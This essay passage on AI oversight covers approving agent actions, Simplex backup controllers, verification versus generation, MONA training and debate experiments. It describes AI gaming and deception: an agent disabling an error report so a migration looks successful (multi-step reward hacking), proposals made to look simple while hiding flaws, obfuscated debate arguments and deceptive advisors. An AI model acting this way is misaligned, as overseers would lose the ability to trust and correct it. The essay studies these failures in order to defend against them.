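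Failed attacks can support the claim that a system resists attackers with similar skill and resources, but not the claim that no exploit exists. Finding an exploit can take thousands of hours, but once someone publishes it, others may need only minutes to use it. A developer who relies on attacks being difficult therefore also needs a way to detect the first successful attack and respond.

OpenAI defends this approach, known as iterative deployment. After pausing its long-task model, it added safeguards, restored limited access and concluded that the experience reinforced the value of learning from gradual use. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before he resigned, argues that the approach "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to build in layers of protection before failures occur, as nuclear plants and airports do. His reason, according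 to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, is that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. Companies can learn from the first failure only if people can still correct the system afterwards.

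## Approving an action, a plan or an answer

Once an AI system is in use, overseers may have to approve a single action, a plan or an answer. They make a policy claim when they approve a plan that fixes everything the system will do, and usually a position claim when they approve an action and leave the later ones open.

### A database migration

Suppose an AI agent asks for permission to move a company's customer records to a new database. Three rounds follow the move. In each round, one of ten events occurs, such as a full disk or a lost connection, and the agent responds in one of five ways, such as waiting, retrying or restoring a backup. Each round can go 50 ways, so the three rounds together can go 50³ = 125,000 ways. The move succeeds if every record survives.

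Suppose the agent also submits a recovery script that fixes its reply to every event. Write e for an event and r for a reply. The claim is then

*for all* e₁, e₂, e₃, the script preserves the records.

There are 10³ = 1,000 sequences of events. A program could try them all on a copy of the system in about 17 hours, at one minute per test. One failing sequence refutes the plan, and anyone can check the failure by replaying three events.

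Now suppose the agent asks only to begin the migration and will choose its replies as it goes. The claim becomes

For every e₁ there is an r₁ such that for every e₂ there is an r₂ such that for every e₃ there is an r₃ that preserves the records.

A failing sequence no longer refutes the claim, because a different reply might have saved the records. To refute it, an objector has to name one event for the first round, one for the second round after each of the five replies, and one for the third round after each of the 25 pairs of replies. This tree has 31 events and 5³ = 125 lines, and the records must be lost in every line.

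An overseer might try to simplify the question by asking whether the migration is safe instead of whether it is the best option. This removes the comparison with other options, such as waiting until the weekend. But if "safe" means that the agent will be able to preserve the records, the claim still depends on the agent's later replies, so the alternation remains, though committing to the script would remove it.

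"Safe" can also mean that the records will survive whatever the agent does. This claim has no alternation either, and one sequence of events and replies that loses a record refutes it. It is the right claim for an agent that might choose harmful replies, because a good reply protects the records only if the agent chooses it. But few useful actions meet this standard. The migration fails it if any of the five replies could ever lose a record.

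A commitment also has to be binding. If the agent can abandon the script halfway through, the 1,000 tests apply to a policy it may not follow. A separate program could run the script and refuse other commands, but the company then could not use any better reply the agent thought of during the migration. The tests also cover only the ten listed events, so an eleventh could still cause a failure.

### Keeping a backup controller ready

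Engineers can use the Simplex architecture to leave a system free to choose its own actions while committing only to what happens in an emergency. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes this design, which was then about 20 years old. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A decision module checks that controller's commands and can switch to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified in advance.

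The check relies on a set R of recoverable states. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it, every state in R satisfies the safety rules, and the backup controller can start from any state in R and stay in R from then on. The decision module can therefore allow an action whenever

*for all* events that could occur during the next step, the resulting state is in R.

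This check covers only one step ahead, because the proof about the backup controller covers everything after that. In the migration, it would mean checking ten events before each step instead of 1,000 sequences. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a version in which R is an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx is less than 1. Engineers calculate the matrix P in advance, so the check can be quick because the module only has to evaluate one formula.

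Suppose a car with a top speed of 20 metres per second is driving towards a wall, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs up to 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the module checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the module should switch to the backup controller when the wall is 42 metres away.

However, the module also blocks actions that would have been safe. If the backup controller can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop, and the module takes over at 102 metres even if the main controller could have stopped in half that distance. A blocked action shows only that this backup might not be able to recover from it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that simple switching rules take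 little computation to run but become conservative when the underlying safety proofs are restrictive. The backup may also keep the machine safe without finishing the machine's task.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues present a system that checks the backup controller's proposed commands while the machine is running, so the controller doesn't have to be verified in advance. They prove that this is safe and use it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks that occasionally give unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that such a system can always return to the last safe trajectory it computed.

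All these methods need a model of how the system behaves. Engineers have good models of brakes and aircraft, but an agent working with a company's software may encounter events that no model covers. A tested restore script is still useful there, though it offers weaker protection than a proof.

### Five common requests

The same distinction applies to many everyday requests:

| Request | What the overseer has to believe | What would refute it |
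|---|---|---|
| Code patch with a specification | The patched program meets the specification for every input | One input for which it doesn't |
| Design choice | No other design would turn out better, given good decisions later | A strategy that does better with another design, and one showing that the chosen design can't match it |
| Research plan with later steps open | Whatever the early results are, some way of continuing leads to a useful answer | Results that defeat every way of continuing |
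| Factual answer | The answer is true | A reliable measurement or source that contradicts it |
| Action with a fixed undo procedure | The procedure restores the previous state, whatever happens first | One event after which it doesn't |

A research plan becomes a policy claim if it says in advance what the researchers will do after every possible result.

The form of a request doesn't determine how hard it is to judge. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, one person describes hiring a contractor to write part of an app. Formally specifying what the code should do could take as much work as writing it. The same comment mentions a biology paper that claims a certain protein influences inflammation after skull surgery. A reader has only one claim to check, with no opponent and no later moves, but can't reliably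 tell from the paper alone whether it is true.

If an action can be undone, the overseer has to look ahead only until the undo. In the migration, if a procedure can restore the old database after each round, the overseer has to check only ten events at a time. But restoring yesterday's backup deletes today's orders, and no procedure can recall an email that a customer has already read. The overseer therefore has to check which effects the procedure reverses and how long it remains available.

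### Can overseers judge what they could not have proposed?

Some AI safety researchers expect that overseers can check the work of systems more capable than themselves. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, defends this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He says that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also expects AI systems to help by finding problems in ideas and suggesting improvements. But he says this argument isn't central to his plans for making AI safe.

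Wentworth gives a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. He argues that people think checking is easier because they are thinking of problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check.

Several commenters reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because the overseer can send back any that is too hard to understand and ask for a simpler one. In the migration example, the company could accept only recovery scripts that its engineers can follow. This works against obviously confusing proposals, but it may not stop one designed to look simple and safe while hiding a flaw.

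A critic could make such flaws easier to catch. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike says that if a language model points out a possible bug, he can check it much more easily than he could have found it. A commenter on Wentworth's post makes the same argument about security holes. Another objects that an overseer can fix every problem the critic reports but still needs a reason to trust the critic when it says that none are left.

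One commenter distinguishes checking a plan for a hidden message, which is closer to coNP, from checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world, which may be closer to PSPACE. In the migration example, a critic can show a flaw in the recovery script by listing three events, which an engineer can replay. To show that the migration itself is unsafe, the critic has to present 125 lines, and the engineer has to check that none of them leaves out a reply. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for fixed plans than for open-ended actions.

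In his later essay, Wentworth applies his doubts to ordinary shopping. He believes most things in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known what to look for when he bought them. He expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI to have the same problem. Some commenters answer that this shows checking is hard but not that it is harder than doing the work, since a buyer who can't recognise a bad refrigerator would have even more trouble building a good one. Others say that Christiano doesn't believe checking is generally easy.

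The two sides are partly discussing different standards. Checking work can be much easier than doing it and still miss one serious flaw in a hundred. That miss rate may be acceptable for a refrigerator, but not for an action that could cause irreversible harm. Before approving such an action, an overseer needs an estimate of how often the checks miss serious flaws, and knowing that checking is easier than doing the work doesn't provide one.

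### Training on an overseer's foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) use approval of individual steps to train agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards for later results also reinforce the earlier steps that led to them. An agent can therefore learn multi-step reward hacking, a strategy of several steps that earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

For example, the database agent might learn to disable an error report in the first round so that the migration appears successful in the third. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of where the step is likely to lead. Disabling the report would then earn a reward only if the overseer approved of it at the time, regardless of whether the migration later appeared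 successful. The experiments covered test-driven programming, loan applications and a simple grid world.

This removes an incentive to set up later deception, but it relies on the overseer's foresight. The overseer estimates the answer to a position claim at each step, and may reward a harmful step that looks good. The agent may also fail to learn a useful step, such as a strong chess move that looks like a blunder, if the overseer can't see its purpose.

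### Debate as a single line of play

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In the migration, an objector would name the first event, a defender would choose a reply, and they would continue for three rounds. The judge would only have to decide whether the records survived in that one sequence of events and replies.

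If the migration is safe, a defender who plays perfectly can preserve the records whatever the objector says. If it isn't, a perfect objector can make sure they are lost. So if both sides play perfectly, one line with three events and three replies settles the claim. Irving and colleagues prove that with optimal play and polynomially many steps, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE this way. If the judge only checks single answers, it is limited to NP.

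The result of a debate depends on how well both sides play. A weak defender can lose a debate about a safe migration by choosing the wrong reply. The judge sees only the exchange that took place and can't tell from it whether a better reply existed.

Playing well can also take too much computation. A defender who searches exhaustively for the right reply to the first event may have to examine 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 continuations. With 20 rounds, there would be about 10³³. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original proposal assumes the honest side can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They design protocols in which the honest side needs to simulate only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

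*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that these protocols treat the human's occasional judgements as correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, so the paper's own guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the human makes an error in carrying out the check.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. In earlier experiments, debaters defending a wrong answer sometimes built long, complicated arguments that their honest opponents couldn't rebut briefly. Each argument contained a mistake, but neither the opponent nor the judge could say where.

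### Chess with deceptive advisors

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes using chess to test whether a weak player can use advice from stronger players who may be lying. It explains that honest advisors may struggle to gain trust because the best moves can look strange to the player receiving the advice, and because a dishonest advisor can say anything an honest one can.

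*Deception Chess* reports one such game. The player, Alex, was much weaker than his three advisors. The organiser roughly estimated his rating at 800 to 900 and theirs at up to 1,500 to 1,600. One advisor was honest and two wanted him to lose, but he didn't know which was which. His opponent was a chess program that the organiser rated at about 1,200 to 1,300. Alex and his advisors discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours.

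Alex won, but he was 70% confident that one of the deceptive advisors was the honest one. He tried to judge the moves instead of the advisors, and said he recognised many good moves he wouldn't have thought of himself. That fits Christiano's view, but Alex's first serious mistake was accepting a bad pawn move from a deceptive advisor.

At move 21, the honest advisor recommended moving the queen to an active square. A deceptive advisor also thought this was the best move, but invented a warning that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a quieter move. Computer analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie saved him from a mistake that might have lost the game.

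The win is weak evidence that people can see through deceptive advice. Alex didn't play a comparison game without advisors, and the program gave away several pawns. One deceptive advisor had mostly suggested good moves to gain trust, planning to betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before he could. The organiser ran only two games.

### Debate experiments with weaker judges

In most studies of debate, a judge chooses between answers, which makes accuracy easier to measure. These studies often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that, across several studies, judges were less accurate with consultancy when the advisor had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

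In early experiments with human judges and questions about short stories, one team found that debate didn't help, while another found that it did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the second team attributed the different results to differences in setup. The second team let debates continue until the judge was ready to stop, and its judges could ask questions but couldn't read the story. The first team's judges could read it for a limited time. Debate may therefore have helped partly by giving judges quotations they couldn't otherwise see.

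*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. When the arguing models could choose which answer to defend, the judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters also made the judges more accurate, but the gain was smaller than in earlier studies.

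*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, and in debate a critic could agree or disagree with it. Judges could see the full problem and the proposed solution. The last column shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

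| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

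The two small changes were not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided most of the benefit. This makes sense for these tasks because one input that breaks a program is enough to show that the program is wrong. The experiment is good evidence that critics can help judges check answers, but it doesn't test whether debate can settle claims that depend on many later replies.

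Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people as judges across five experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, read an exchange, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. They argued at the same time because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had found that taking turns favours the second speaker. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

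| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate followed by weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people correct their beliefs, but individual judges still did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started well below 50% and had more room to improve than the consultancy group. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related claim after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

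In most settings, debate didn't give language models a comparable gain. Adding model judges didn't significantly improve group accuracy either. When similar judges discussed their answers, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in more varied panels.
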